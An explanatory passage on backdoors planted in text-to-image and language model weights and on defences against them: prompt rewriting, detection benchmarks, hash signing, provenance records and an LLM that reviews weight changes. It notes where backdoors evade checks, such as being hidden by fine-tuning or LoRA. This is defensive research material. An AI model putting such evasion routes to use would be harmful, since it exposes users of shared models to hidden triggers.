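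Entanglement can make a backdoor more robust. *PEPPER* (2025) found that replacing words with synonyms often fails to disable a backdoor, because the attack may also affect nearby concepts in the text encoder. PEPPER rewrites the whole prompt with words that are further away in meaning but describe a similar picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte". Longer and more detailed prompts also weakened the backdoors. This can protect a user even if nobody has found the trigger, but the backdoor stays in the weights, so anyone running the model without the rewriting step is still exposed.

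*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests a defence against five attacks, including EvilEdit, which edits weights directly. The paper checks whether the defence can both detect a backdoored prompt and identify the words responsible. A defender who knows those words can tell which concept to examine in the weights.

For each attack, the test uses 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 that activate the backdoor. In normal use, almost every prompt would be ordinary. A detector could score above 95% on this test and still interrupt one in twenty harmless requests by wrongly flagging them.

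### Checking where the weights came from

The most dependable check examines the weight file itself rather than the model's outputs. If a developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short code calculated from its contents, a user can compare it with the hash of the downloaded copy. Changing even one weight changes the hash, however well the edit is isolated. If the developer also signs the hash, the user can check that it came from the developer and not from whoever altered the file.

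A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not that the developer's own model is safe. It is also of little use for the many models that people modify and share for legitimate reasons, because a version fine-tuned for medical questions or compressed to run on a laptop will have a different hash from the original. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that people can upload and download such models without any verification.

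For these models, a provenance record would have to state which model the developer started from and how each later version was made. Someone could then repeat the documented changes or examine the difference between versions. A small edit on its own would be easy to see in that difference, but fine-tuning changes many weights at once and could hide it. Guo and colleagues suggest watermarks that reveal tampering, but describe them as a temporary patch.

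*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests whether a language model can review such differences. Given a one-page summary of each weight change, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates to a small model and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. These backdoors came from full fine-tuning, not model editing. The researchers could not show that the reviewer did better than a simple script, and the reviewer found no backdoors in weights added with LoRA.

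The false alarms would matter more on a large public site. If one update in 1,000 had a backdoor and the same error rates applied, 100,000 updates would produce about 85 correct warnings and 2,200 false ones. A reviewer like this could help people choose which updates to examine first, but a warning alone would be a poor reason to remove a model.
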